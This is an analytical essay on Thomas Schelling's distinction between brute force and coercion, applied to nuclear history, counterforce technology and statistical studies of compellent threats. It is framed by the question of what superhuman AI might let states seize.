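# Brute Force and the Power to Hurt: Schelling's Distinction Applied to Advanced AI

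## What is the difference between taking something and making someone give it up?

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of military strength, brute force and the power to hurt, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army uses brute force when it takes or keeps something by overcoming the opponent's strength, whatever the opponent chooses to do. A government uses its power to hurt when it threatens pain or loss and the other side gives way to avoid it. Changing an opponent's choices by such threats is usually called coercion.

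Schelling came to strategy from the study of bargaining. He never served in the armed forces, as a critical essay in Military Strategy Magazine points out. He helped administer the Marshall Plan and earned a doctorate in economics at Harvard before he began publishing on conflict in the 1950s. Security scholars have used his vocabulary ever since.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a threat, unlike brute force, leaves the outcome partly up to the party being threatened. Superhuman AI would outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including weapons research and military planning. It might therefore let a state take by force some of what it can now get only with a rival's consent. How much it could take depends first on what brute force can obtain.

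### Strength and pain

A country with enough force to overcome its opponent's does not need to bargain. It can drive out an invader, occupy a province or disarm a garrison regardless of what anyone there wants. Hurting people does not in itself take or protect territory. Apart from satisfying revenge or cruelty, it can only help the side inflicting the pain by changing how someone behaves. Schelling therefore treats the power to hurt as bargaining power and its use as diplomacy, however vicious.

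A commander who plans to storm a fortress needs to know about its walls, its guns and the number of its defenders, but not what they would accept in exchange for it. A commander who wants them to open the gates has to know what they value and what they fear. Tami Davis Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, a 2020 introduction for officers, concludes that coercion depends heavily on good intelligence and is open to cultural misunderstanding, while brute force is not. Schelling also points out that force can work against weeds and floods, but a threat needs a victim who can suffer or has something to lose. The threat of a collision, he adds, is useless against an unmanned vehicle.

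Opposing capacities to inflict pain also don't cancel each other the way opposing strengths can. Two equal armies facing each other across a river may each keep the other from crossing. But two sides that can burn each other's towns may both do so, since being able to burn the enemy's town does nothing to save one's own. In Schelling's example of Cyprus, Greeks and Turks could go on hurting each other indefinitely, although neither could seize what it wanted or physically shield itself. Schelling makes one major qualification. The enemy's ability to hurt back doesn't reduce a government's capacity to hurt, but it does affect how willing the government is to carry out its threat, and so how far anyone believes it.

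Unlike brute force, which succeeds when an army uses it, the power to hurt succeeds best when its owner holds it back, because only harm that is still to come can be used to bargain. A kidnapper who kills the hostage can no longer demand a ransom for the hostage's life. Schelling observes that the threat of violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War, though Denmark came through almost unharmed by European standards. Coercers do often hurt people first to show that they mean it. American forces bombarded the port of Vera Cruz for days in 1847, and when they took Mexico City later that year, they didn't need to spell out what they could do to it. The Mexican government still gave in because of the damage it could avoid, not the damage already done.

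Schelling does not reduce the distinction to the difference between using force and threatening it. Carrying out a threat may not help a government get what it wants. For example, devastating an attacker's cities after an attack does nothing to stop the attack itself. In other cases, a forcible act is so destructive that the prospect of it works as a threat. The two ideas overlap in some operations but not in others, so he thinks it worth keeping them separate.

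### What a threat needs in order to work

A coercer must make clear what it wants, and sometimes also what it does not want. It must also convince the victim that the harm depends on the victim's own conduct, and that the harm will stop, or never start, if the victim complies. People who threaten tend to neglect this last assurance, but a threat is useless without it, because someone who expects to die either way has no reason to obey.

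Coercion also requires that the victim would rather comply than suffer the threatened pain, and that the coercer would rather have compliance than inflict it. If the coercer most wanted the victim to suffer, and the victim most wanted to deny the coercer satisfaction, they would hurt each other as much as they could. The essay in Military Strategy Magazine includes two further conditions in its summary of Schelling's list. The coercer must be able and willing to do the harm, and must give the victim a definite and adequate time to comply.

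How hard these conditions are to meet depends on whether the coercer wants to prevent an action or bring one about. Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from acting. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, uses a threat to make an opponent act or stop something it has already begun. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the harm follows only if the opponent acts. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the coercer often starts the harm at once and continues it until the opponent complies. The deadline must leave the opponent enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to.

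A demand is also harder to convey when the aim is to compel rather than deter. Biddle repeats Schelling's example of the Western garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. Everyone could see what it was there to prevent. If the same troops had pushed into East Berlin to make the Soviets give way, nobody could have told from the move how far back the Soviets were supposed to go. Being compelled is also more humiliating, because the government gives way in public, whereas a deterred government can say that it never meant to attack and nobody can prove otherwise.

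(Some later writers use "coercion" for compellence alone. Here it covers deterrence too, as it did for Schelling.)

### The horse and the water

The chapter's most important passage for AI is a short one on the limits of strength. Schelling writes that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." Force alone, he says, cannot even lead a horse to water, because it can only drag the horse there and still cannot make it drink.

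His other example comes from unarmed combat. A police officer can disable a man with blows, but then has to get an injured man to jail. With a "come-along" hold, the officer bends the man's arm so that resisting hurts and walking brings relief. The threat of pain gets the man to walk to jail himself.

"Collaboration" here means compliance, with or without goodwill. It covers any act or restraint by the other side that an aim depends on, from signing a treaty to turning up for work under an occupation. Almost everything people want from each other depends on it. The exceptions Schelling allows are keeping people out, driving them out and killing them, insofar as an army does these things physically. Getting an enemy to stop shooting or walk away requires a decision from him. The power to hurt accomplishes almost nothing directly, but it is more versatile than brute force because a threat might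 induce a person to do anything he is able to do.

Enough strength will achieve any aim that requires nothing of the other side. When an aim does require the other side to do something, the stronger party has to induce it or find a way to manage without it. The second option is easy to overlook in Schelling's examples. Four officers with a stretcher can carry a man to jail if he won't walk, and someone with a winch may not care that dragging a horse takes more effort than leading it. But no amount of equipment lets the owner drink on the horse's behalf. Some of the collaboration that conquerors have needed is like the walk to jail, which a well-equipped captor could do without, and some is like the drinking, which only the other party can do. Schelling did not make this distinction, and he had little reason to in 1966.

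### The same acts with different purposes

An observer often cannot tell brute force from coercion by the violence alone. One of Schelling's examples is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Soldiers used brute force when they hunted Comanches down to exterminate them, because the Comanches were in the way or because someone wanted their land. When soldiers raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave, they were using coercion, or trying to, though the villagers might have suffered much the same in either case.

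Verdun, the long battle of attrition that Germany opened against France in 1916, can be read either way, because the same French casualties could have served either purpose. The Germans saw themselves as grinding up French soldiers by the hundred thousand. If the purpose was to remove the French infantry as an obstacle, the offensive was a contest of strength, and it would have worked once France had too few men to hold the line, whatever anyone in Paris felt about it. If the purpose was to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable, it was coercion, and it could have worked while the French army was still able to hold. Prisons can also serve either purpose. A state that locks criminals up to keep them off the streets can measure its success by the number of inmates, but a state that wants to frighten people out of crime is most successful when it has no one to lock up.

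These examples define the difference by the attacker's purpose, but purposes are often mixed or unknown, as Schelling admits. In *Bombing to Win*, a study of air campaigns meant to force concessions, Robert Pape (1996) looks instead at the decision facing the target. In 1943 the Allies did not expect any Axis power to surrender before they had beaten it decisively, but Italy surrendered in September, when they held only a tiny part of the Italian mainland. Pape counts this as successful coercion, although nobody had designed it as such, because the Italian government could have fought on and chose to stop. This is the better test here because historians can at least try to determine whether an outcome depended on somebody's choice, and the examples of the horse and the come-along hold raise the same question.

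Whether an act counts as brute force or coercion depends on whose choice is being considered. During the first German raids on London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. For the people underneath them, the bombs were only a source of pain, which might drive them to flee or stay away from work. Churchill's government lost efficiency through disrupted transport and absent workers, but a few casualties were not going to frighten the cabinet into anything. Similarly, on a battlefield, fear coerces the soldier who throws down his rifle, while his commanding general only has fewer troops. Much of what counts as brute force between governments therefore consists of frightening individual people.

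### Punishment and denial

A threat can work by punishment or by denial. Punishment leaves the target able to resist but threatens more harm than it will want to suffer. Denial threatens to make the target's effort fail, so that suffering any harm for it would be pointless. Strategists had long used both terms about deterrence, and Pape applied them to compellence. By his definition, punishment usually falls on civilians, though killing soldiers to exploit a public's dislike of casualties also counts. Denial attacks the target's military means of taking or holding what is in dispute.

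He sets out the target's reasoning in a simple formula:

R = B · p(B) − C · p(C)

R is the value of resisting, B the benefits that resistance might secure, p(B) the chance of securing them, C the costs of resistance, and p(C) the chance of suffering them. The target concedes when R drops below zero.

Suppose a province is worth 100 to a government that has a 60 per cent chance of keeping it by fighting, and fighting brings an 80 per cent chance of damage worth 50. Resistance is worth 60 − 40 = 20, so the government fights. An attacker using punishment might raise the damage to 80. Resistance is then worth 60 − 64 = −4, and the government gives in. An attacker using denial leaves the damage unchanged but cuts the chance of keeping the province to 30 per cent. Resistance is then worth 30 − 40 = −10, and the government gives in even though it was willing to bear the same damage when its chances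 were better. Pape likewise argues that people tolerate losses while they hope to win, but find them intolerable once that hope has gone. He also describes a "risk" strategy, which starts gently and raises the likelihood of pain step by step. In the example the damage was already likely, so making it certain only lowers the value of resistance to 60 − 50 = 10, and the government still fights. Pape also thinks that in wartime the coercer's willingness to do damage is seldom in doubt, and that the harder question is whether it can do enough.

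The value of the province stays at 100 throughout. Pape holds that an attacker can rarely change how much a disputed territory matters to its defenders, because their attachment comes from national feeling and security concerns, which a hostile army is unlikely to weaken. His critics have often found these categories too mechanistic, according to a retrospective in War on the Rocks, and the four-term formula does leave out much that influences governments. It is still useful for keeping track of what an attacker is trying to change.

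### Objections to the distinction

The distinction looks least secure in the case of denial. Denial is a threat, since it works by changing what the target decides, but it threatens brute force. Pape concedes that the line between denial and fighting to win is ambiguous, because both confront the target with military failure, and because attackers commonly pursue both and take whichever succeeds first. How much they overlap varies. North Vietnam's 1972 offensive was an ambitious conventional campaign that fairly modest damage could undermine. Iraq's plan for keeping Kuwait in 1991 was only to kill thousands of attacking soldiers, so to convince Iraq that even this would fail, an attacker had to do almost everything that outright victory required. Pape concludes that if denial works best, the surest way to win concessions without a decisive victory is to show that one could win decisively.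 One clear difference is that a plan that depends on surprise may work very well as force but has no value as a threat, since the attacker can't reveal it beforehand.

A broader objection is that real wars mix force and coercion together. The essay in Military Strategy Magazine takes Schelling's own case of the campaigns against Native Americans and describes a cycle of threats, negotiations, attacks and renewed negotiations, in which the US government used attrition and terror and also turned some tribes against others. Hunger, grief, exhaustion and promises of relief probably all contributed to people giving in, and each may have worked only because of the rest. On this view, asking whether any one of them was decisive misdescribes what happened. Flávio Pedroso Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, goes further. He starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's definition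 of war, an act of force to make the enemy do our will, and infers that coercion was never separate from war. What Pape counts as successful coercion is, for Mendes, just war that stops short of overthrowing the enemy. This is a stronger objection to Pape than to Schelling, because Pape presents coercion as an alternative to military victory that takes fewer lives and resources, while Schelling devoted much of his chapter to coercive violence inside wars.

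Biddle describes, with some sympathy, why many American officers object to Schelling's distinction. They feel that one fights an enemy and does not bargain with him. "Coercion" sounds to them like blackmail, and "brute force" like the indiscriminate violence that their profession exists to prevent. US joint doctrine has instead used "annihilation" and "erosion", which match Schelling's categories only roughly, and a draft revision still unpublished in 2020 used his word "compellence" for what he had called brute force. Biddle prefers "forcible action", a phrase Schelling himself used later in the book. Most of this dispute is about words, but the officers also dislike the idea that success should depend on the enemy's cooperation, which they correctly recognize as part of the theory. Biddle worries that people who resist this idea overestimate their chances of a quick and easy victory.

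The best reply to all these objections is that the distinction classifies the ways an effect comes about, not wars or weapons. Schelling says that some acts work in both ways. He notes that nobody was ever quite clear whether the blockades of the American South and of Germany were meant to make the war unendurable for the population or to deprive the armies of supplies, and since either result was welcome, nobody had to decide. We can still ask afterwards which mechanism was at work, and the answer matters because the two fail for different reasons. A blockade meant to coerce can stop every ship and still fail if the government would rather let its people go hungry than yield, whereas a blockade meant to disarm can succeed even if the government never yields.

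The Gulf War of 1990–91 involved deterrence, compellence and brute force. In Biddle's account, the United States first sent troops to the region to deter Iraq from moving into Saudi Arabia. Air strikes on Iraq then served largely to compel it to withdraw from Kuwait, while strikes on Kuwait served mainly to wear down the Iraqi forces there. The invasion would drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait whether or not Saddam Hussein agreed to leave.

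## Why are nuclear weapons better at threatening than at taking?

Some of the governments that sent armies to Kuwait in 1991 also had nuclear weapons, which could have killed most of the people in Iraq but could not have policed Kuwait City. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* Schelling makes the same point about the Cold War. Nobody believed that the Soviet Union could take Hawaii, New York or Chicago from the United States, even though it might destroy people and buildings there. The United States could likewise destroy a large part of Russia, but Schelling thought it almost out of the question that Americans could conquer the country and use its economy, unless they threatened disaster and the Russians complied.

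### Hurting without winning

Between roughly equal opponents, an army once had to defeat the enemy's troops before it could do its worst to the enemy nation. In the First World War, the Allied line, rather than restraint, kept the Germans from bayoneting French civilians by the million. An army that had won could do as it liked. Persian, Greek and Roman victors often killed the men of military age and sold the women and children, and the losers could do nothing comparable in return. Schelling calls military victory "the price of admission" to this kind of violence. Victory also protected the winner's own people, which helps explain why leaders who felt sure of winning were sometimes enthusiastic about war.

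Rockets began to change this before nuclear weapons did. The German V-2 flew over the armies and hit London, but it carried too little explosive to make the British government give in. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a government able to deliver them can devastate a country without first defeating its army. If both sides have them, each can devastate the other, and winning on the battlefield no longer keeps a country's own cities safe.

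A nuclear attack destroys the people, farms, factories and ports that make a province worth taking. Schelling adds that in earlier wars a country could expect to become too weak to fight before it became too weak to survive, so it could surrender while much of it was intact. If an attacker can destroy the enemy's forces only by destroying the country around them, the victor has little left to occupy and no hostage left to bargain with. This conclusion depends on how much an attacker has to destroy to disarm its opponent, which better technology can change.

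### The ice pick

Schelling argues that, contrary to common belief, human beings had the means to exterminate whole nations before they had nuclear weapons. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and the United States could probably have killed everyone in the Japanese islands with bombing, blockade, invasion and, if necessary, the deliberate spread of disease. He remarks that nuclear weapons can do little to defenceless people that an ice pick can't, and that using ice picks would not have strained the American economy.

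Schelling could imagine the United States destroying 200 million Russians in a war of his own day, but not 80 million Japanese in 1945. Americans would have lacked the persistence, because the killing would have continued long after victory, when the fury of the war had faded and somebody still had to keep ordering it. A nuclear war can cause the same destruction in less time than a person can stay awake. This speed makes the threat easier to believe, since a government that could never sustain years of massacre might still kill as many people in an afternoon.

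Speed also changes when restraint has to happen. In the Second World War, the main restraint came at the surrender, when the victors chose not to inflict the further violence they could have. In a nuclear war, restraint would have to come during the fighting, because afterwards there might be nobody left to spare. Schelling doesn't think the weapons make a sudden, total war inevitable. He imagines a war in which only one bomb could fall per day, which would look more like a vast terrorist campaign. He also admits that slowness doesn't guarantee restraint. After the Battle of the Marne in 1914, the governments fighting the First World War kept fighting even though they had years to reconsider their aims and make peace.

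Schelling applies the same argument to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States gained little militarily by destroying two industrial cities in a country it had nearly beaten. He says the political target was "the survivors in Tokyo", who could expect more such attacks and could still order a surrender. Killing everyone with the authority to surrender would have defeated this purpose. Historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, compared with the blockade and the Soviet entry into the war, but Schelling's point about how the bombs were meant to work doesn't depend on the answer. He also notes that ordinary military action had first brought American aircraft within range. Hiroshima is therefore weak evidence of what nuclear weapons can obtain from a country that still has a powerful army.

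### The American monopoly

The years from 1945 to 1949 are a better test, because nobody could retaliate against the United States in kind until the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. If only the fear of nuclear retaliation kept a nuclear state from getting its way, the monopoly should have given the United States something close to control over its rival. But during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

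The arsenal was small for most of that time. The US Department of Energy (1993) counts 2 weapons for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. Gartner's figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* are higher, with 6 in 1945, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. The official figures are probably the better guide, but both series show steep growth at the end. The B-29, the first aircraft to carry these weapons, carried one bomb at a time (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013). Very few people knew how many bombs there were. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

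American planners did not think of these bombs mainly as a threat. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that they treated atomic bombing as a continuation of the air campaigns of the Second World War, with much the same targets. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved a report that gave equal weight to destroying industry and to making an enemy yield through terror. The war plans that followed put industry first:

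- Pincher, which planners drafted in 1946, called for an immediate air offensive from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilized to invade the Soviet Union. The planners hoped that the bombing might make the invasion unnecessary.
- Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs approved in November 1947, assumed that fewer forces would be available. Its planners expected to kill many civilians and regarded their suffering as a bonus.
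- Crankshaft, from 1948, covered refineries, power plants, aircraft factories and command centres. Its planners considered attacking the Soviet people directly to break their will, but they drew back because they did not understand well enough how killing people would do that.

In coercion theory, this is mostly denial or plain force. The officers who planned how to use the world's only atomic bombs did not count on winning a war with them alone.

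### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs what an atomic offensive would achieve. They gave the question to a committee of army, navy and air force officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, which made what seems to have been the first systematic estimate. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949), examined the opening phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which the Strategic Air Command would attack 70 target areas in about thirty days, mainly with atomic bombs. The committee had to assume that every planned bomb would reach its target, although others were still studying whether the bombers could get through.

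Even on this generous assumption, the committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not permanently. It could kill up to 2.7 million people and harm 4 million more, in cities with a combined population of 28 million. The Soviet Union had lost roughly 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering. The committee thought bombing would not critically weaken the leadership's power over the population. For most Soviet citizens, it would confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight.

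The offensive would not stop the Soviet army quickly either. Harmon and colleagues judged that Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken later as fuel and supplies ran short. In terms of Pape's formula for the value of resisting, the offensive would greatly raise the costs of the war to the Soviet government, but in the first months it would leave that government's chance of success in Europe largely unchanged. Bombing refineries is a form of denial that takes effect only when fuel stocks run out, and the committee could not say when that would be.

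These officers still called the bomb the only means of rapidly inflicting shock and serious damage on vital parts of the Soviet war effort, and they wanted the United States to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible. They also expected a psychological crisis in the Soviet Union that the Allies could exploit if armies and propaganda followed at once. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the conclusions but noted that damage to selected industries, such as petroleum, would be well above average. They also described the judgments about Soviet morale as informed opinion on a controversial matter. The forecast was never tested, and it concerned an arsenal far smaller than those both countries built later.

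### The case for striking first

Some officers concluded that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, or before it could use one. This is preventive war, an attack meant to stop a threat from growing. Gentile finds that many of its advocates were cryptic about it because it offended the American ideal of never striking first. In 1947 a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged the government to revise its idea of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent this recommendation to the White House with the relevant paragraphs bracketed for the President's attention, and did not argue against it. In his covering letter, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal called the proposed first strike "retaliation".

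The best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, lost his post for recommending it in an interview. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". President Truman, who later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace, rejected the idea.

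Anderson wanted to destroy the Soviet capacity to attack the United States. An attacker can in principle do that alone, if it can find and hit everything that matters. Matthews instead wanted the Soviet Union to cooperate. Bombing could give the Soviet government a reason to cooperate, but the government would still have to choose to do so.

### Why the monopoly did not yield control

The shortage of bombs explains a good deal about the early years. Nobody could devastate a country the size of the Soviet Union with 9 bombs or 13, and the official count for 1948 was still lower than the number of target areas in Trojan. The shortage explains less about 1949, since Harmon's committee assumed that all the planned bombs would be delivered and still expected no surrender. It should also have limited the bomb more as an instrument of force than as a threat, because an attack requires actual bombs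 while a threat depends on what the victim believes, and outsiders knew little about how many bombs there were.

The Soviet army was a more durable obstacle. Despite the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union could still hurt America's allies. It could not bomb Chicago, but according to American studies of the time it could easily overrun much of western Europe. This gave Truman a strong reason for caution, apart from any moral objection. But the Soviet army doesn't fully explain why the United States couldn't control the Soviet Union. Without that army, Americans would still have had to send soldiers and administrators to govern the country, or find Russians to do it for them.

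Moral restraint probably did help to prevent an attack, as Truman's own words and Anderson's dismissal suggest. But it applied mainly to starting a war. The same government's planners accepted killing large numbers of civilians once a war had begun. Restraint also can't account for Harmon's result, because the committee's estimate assumed that Americans would drop everything they had planned to drop.

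The remaining explanation, the limits of bombing itself, best explains why the United States did not gain control of the Soviet Union, as opposed to why it did not attack. Bombs could have ruined refineries and killed people in cities, but the Soviet leadership would still have given orders and most of the population would still have obeyed. A larger arsenal might have destroyed that leadership along with the country, but it would not have installed one that obeyed Washington. The American nuclear monopoly supports Schelling's claim on this point, but it is weaker evidence about threats. Truman made no sustained attempt to use the bomb to compel Soviet concessions, so nobody knows what a more ruthless government might have extorted with it.

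### When the bomb can disarm

Schelling himself gives the strongest qualification to his argument. Two gunfighters facing each other in a Western town can each kill the other, he writes, but only the slower one will die. Less deadly weapons might make both more careful, because a wounded man could shoot back before he died. If a country's nuclear weapons or the machines that carry them are vulnerable, a surprise attack might destroy its means of retaliation. The efficiency of nuclear weapons would then make them ideal for starting a war.

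A counterforce attack targets an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. One that destroyed every weapon would be brute force in the full sense. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that survive an attack. A country with a secure second strike cannot be completely disarmed, so its opponent has to bargain instead.

Counterforce can also be part of a bargain. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should attack Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities, to give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American cities. He presented this as close to conventional military practice, but Schelling thought it was entirely new, though sensible. Armies in the world wars had fought each other first because they could not yet reach the enemy nation. McNamara wanted to spare the cities deliberately, so that they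 could serve as hostages.

A fully successful disarming attack would put the attacker roughly where the United States stood in 1945, but with a far larger arsenal. The attacker could then make threats without fearing nuclear retaliation, which would be an enormous change. But Schelling writes that even total victory provides at best an opportunity for unopposed violence against the enemy population. The victor would still have to threaten people, pay them or do without them to get the defeated country's mines worked or its laws changed.

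### Accuracy and sensing

For much of the Cold War, most analysts thought that disarming a major nuclear power in an attack was practically impossible. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology had already begun to change this. Governments protect their weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), hiding them, and having a great many. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's Belfer Center summary, says that all three protections have weakened.

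Hardening protects a silo against warheads that miss it. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press put the 2017 figure at about 90 per cent, because submarines could determine their own position more accurately and their missiles had better guidance. Suppose an attacker fires at 200 silos and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. With one warhead per silo, an average of about 182 silos would survive the 1985 weapon and 20 would survive the modern one. With two modern warheads per silo, an average of 2 would survive.

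Attackers used to have difficulty following one warhead with another, because the first explosion could destroy the second warhead on its way in. According to Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, Lieber and Press think accuracy removes this problem because a modern warhead may break down in flight but will not explode wide of the silo and leave it intact. A second warhead is therefore needed only when the first has not exploded. Greater accuracy also allows smaller explosions at a height that produces little fallout, so far fewer civilians die. This weakens Schelling's argument where it assumes that an attacker must wreck a country to disarm it.

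Weapons have also become harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster ways to process their data. Lieber and Press add that during parts of the Cold War the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The number of targets has also fallen. The American stockpile alone shrank from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 5,113 in 2009, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010). Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts could be dangerous and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons. They mention artificial intelligence only as one of several advances that add to the effect of accuracy and sensing.

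Critics of Lieber and Press mostly accept the trend but doubt how far it has gone. Snyder and Pelopidas's *New Era or New Error?* (2019) objects that they give no technically valid basis for extending the claim to American missile submarines. Ludvik argues that secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War data, which can show how vulnerable Soviet submarines once were but not how vulnerable any submarine is now. Lieber and Press's most detailed work on mobile missiles covers the roads of North Korea, and they concede in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia or China. They also accept that the most powerful states should be able to keep survivable forces, so the danger falls mainly on weaker ones.

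An attacker who fires two warheads at each of the 200 silos leaves an average of 2 survivors, but has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Firing three at each raises the chance to about 82 per cent, but takes 600 warheads. Even then, the calculation assumes that the missiles are in their silos when the warheads arrive and that the victim has no submarines. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an "optimistic" school of thought, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. On that view, an attacker needs to be nearly certain of destroying every missile, which is much harder than achieving a low average number of survivors.

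The record of small nuclear powers gives this some support. Their arsenals have never been reliably safe, and stronger enemies have considered destroying them. Yet, as Ludvik points out, none of the crises between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike ended in a disarming attack. He attributes this to alliances, norms, geography and, above all, fear of conventional retaliation, which also helped protect the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons.

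## Do states gain more by threats or by seizure?

The American nuclear monopoly is only one case, and Truman hardly tried to use it for compellence, so it reveals little about how often threats work. Political scientists have compiled lists of threats, crises, land seizures and military interventions and counted how they ended. Their results mostly favour seizure, but the gap is less certain than it looks from the raw numbers, because the lists differ in what they include and all tend to miss cases where one side gave way before being threatened.

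### What the bomb adds to a threat

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence. In their view, a compellent threat is more likely to work if the state making the demand (the challenger) could seize the disputed object anyway, or if it could carry out its threat without doing itself too much harm. Nuclear weapons rarely meet the first condition, since they tend to destroy whatever is in dispute. They rarely meet the second either, because destroying the target's capital, for example, might bring sanctions, isolation and new alliances against the challenger, and encourage other states to get nuclear weapons. The target knows that a government might accept these consequences to survive, but probably not to move a border.

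Schelling's answer to this problem was brinkmanship. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, such as putting its missiles on alert, and so frighten its opponent with a danger that neither side fully controls. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders dislike giving up control and rarely do it.

*Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, reports their fullest test, which uses Sechser's database of 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. Because some challengers made demands jointly, these threats yield 242 pairs of challenger and target. Each case must include a demand for a material change and a threat of force, made in words or by moving troops. Demands between states already at war don't count. A threat succeeds only if the target meets every demand and the challenger never has to use force. The 1990 ultimatum to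 Iraq therefore counts as a failure, although the coalition then won the war.

| | Nuclear challenger | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear challengers) |
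| Estimated chance of success against a non-nuclear target | 24% | 40% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Threats accompanied by a show of force | 78% | 74% (non-nuclear challengers) |

The estimates in the third and fourth rows adjust for differences in conventional strength, the history of conflict between the two states, what was at stake, and whether the challenger mobilized its forces. After these adjustments, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could easily be due to chance, so Sechser and Fuhrmann claim that the bomb adds little or nothing to the effectiveness of threats, not that it reduces it. They got similar results when they counted warheads instead of noting who had any, when they dropped the cases before 1945, and when they also accepted partial compliance and fighting that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

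Nuclear challengers succeeded ten times in the whole period, in seven crises. The Suez crisis of 1956 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were the only ones in which anyone even implied a nuclear attack. The challengers got other states to withdraw troops, missiles or artillery, stop building a submarine base, admit weapons inspectors, hold elections and restore a president, but none of the ten successes gave them territory.

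One weakness is the small number of nuclear cases. The chapter counts 49, although its lists contain 51. If every threat were independent, the 12-point gap between the raw success rates would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is consistent with no effect, but hardly with a large nuclear advantage. The threats weren't all independent, because a joint demand by France, Britain and the United States counts as three. However, Sechser and Fuhrmann say that counting only the main challenger changes little.

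Another problem is that a threat depends on what the target believes. South Africa accounts for six of the 41 failures and Israel for five. South Africa did not admit to having built nuclear weapons until 1993, and Israel never has. A weapon that South Africa had not announced is unlikely to have frightened Lesotho much in 1985. Without these two countries, nuclear challengers succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts, or 25 per cent, which is still below the rate for states without nuclear weapons.

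### The case for having more warheads

Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) finds that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a nuclear crisis. This is apparently the opposite of Sechser and Fuhrmann's result, which appeared in the same issue of the same journal. Kroenig argues from brinkmanship that if a nuclear war would hurt one side less than the other, its leaders can accept a higher risk of starting one, so the other side should back down first. In a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, he calls the finding strong and unambiguous and says it holds both among nuclear states and in a sample of all states.

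Much of the disagreement comes from what each database contains. Kroenig uses the International Crisis Behavior project, a list of crises that records who won. According to *Standoffs*, about 85 per cent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages from rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although neither had demanded anything of the other. It also doesn't separate victories achieved by threat from those achieved by winning a war, so studies that use it often count the Gulf War as a success, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure.

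This second difference is decisive for comparing threats with seizure, because a database that combines the two can't show which one worked. Kroenig's question, whether the side with more warheads ends up better off, is still reasonable, since that side could benefit by deterring or fighting its opponent as well as by compelling it. Both findings could therefore be true. But the last row of the table casts doubt on his explanation. If having the bomb made leaders bolder, nuclear challengers should have staged shows of force noticeably more often than others, but they did so at almost the same rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann also find that challengers with more warheads than their targets were no bolder.

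Kroenig's result is also fragile. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and co-authors reran the analysis with other reasonable ways of coding the crises and other statistical models, and the link between superiority and victory did not hold up. They conclude that Kroenig greatly understated the uncertainty and that an assured second strike is the better explanation. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises don't all follow the same logic, so the answer depends heavily on which ones a researcher includes.

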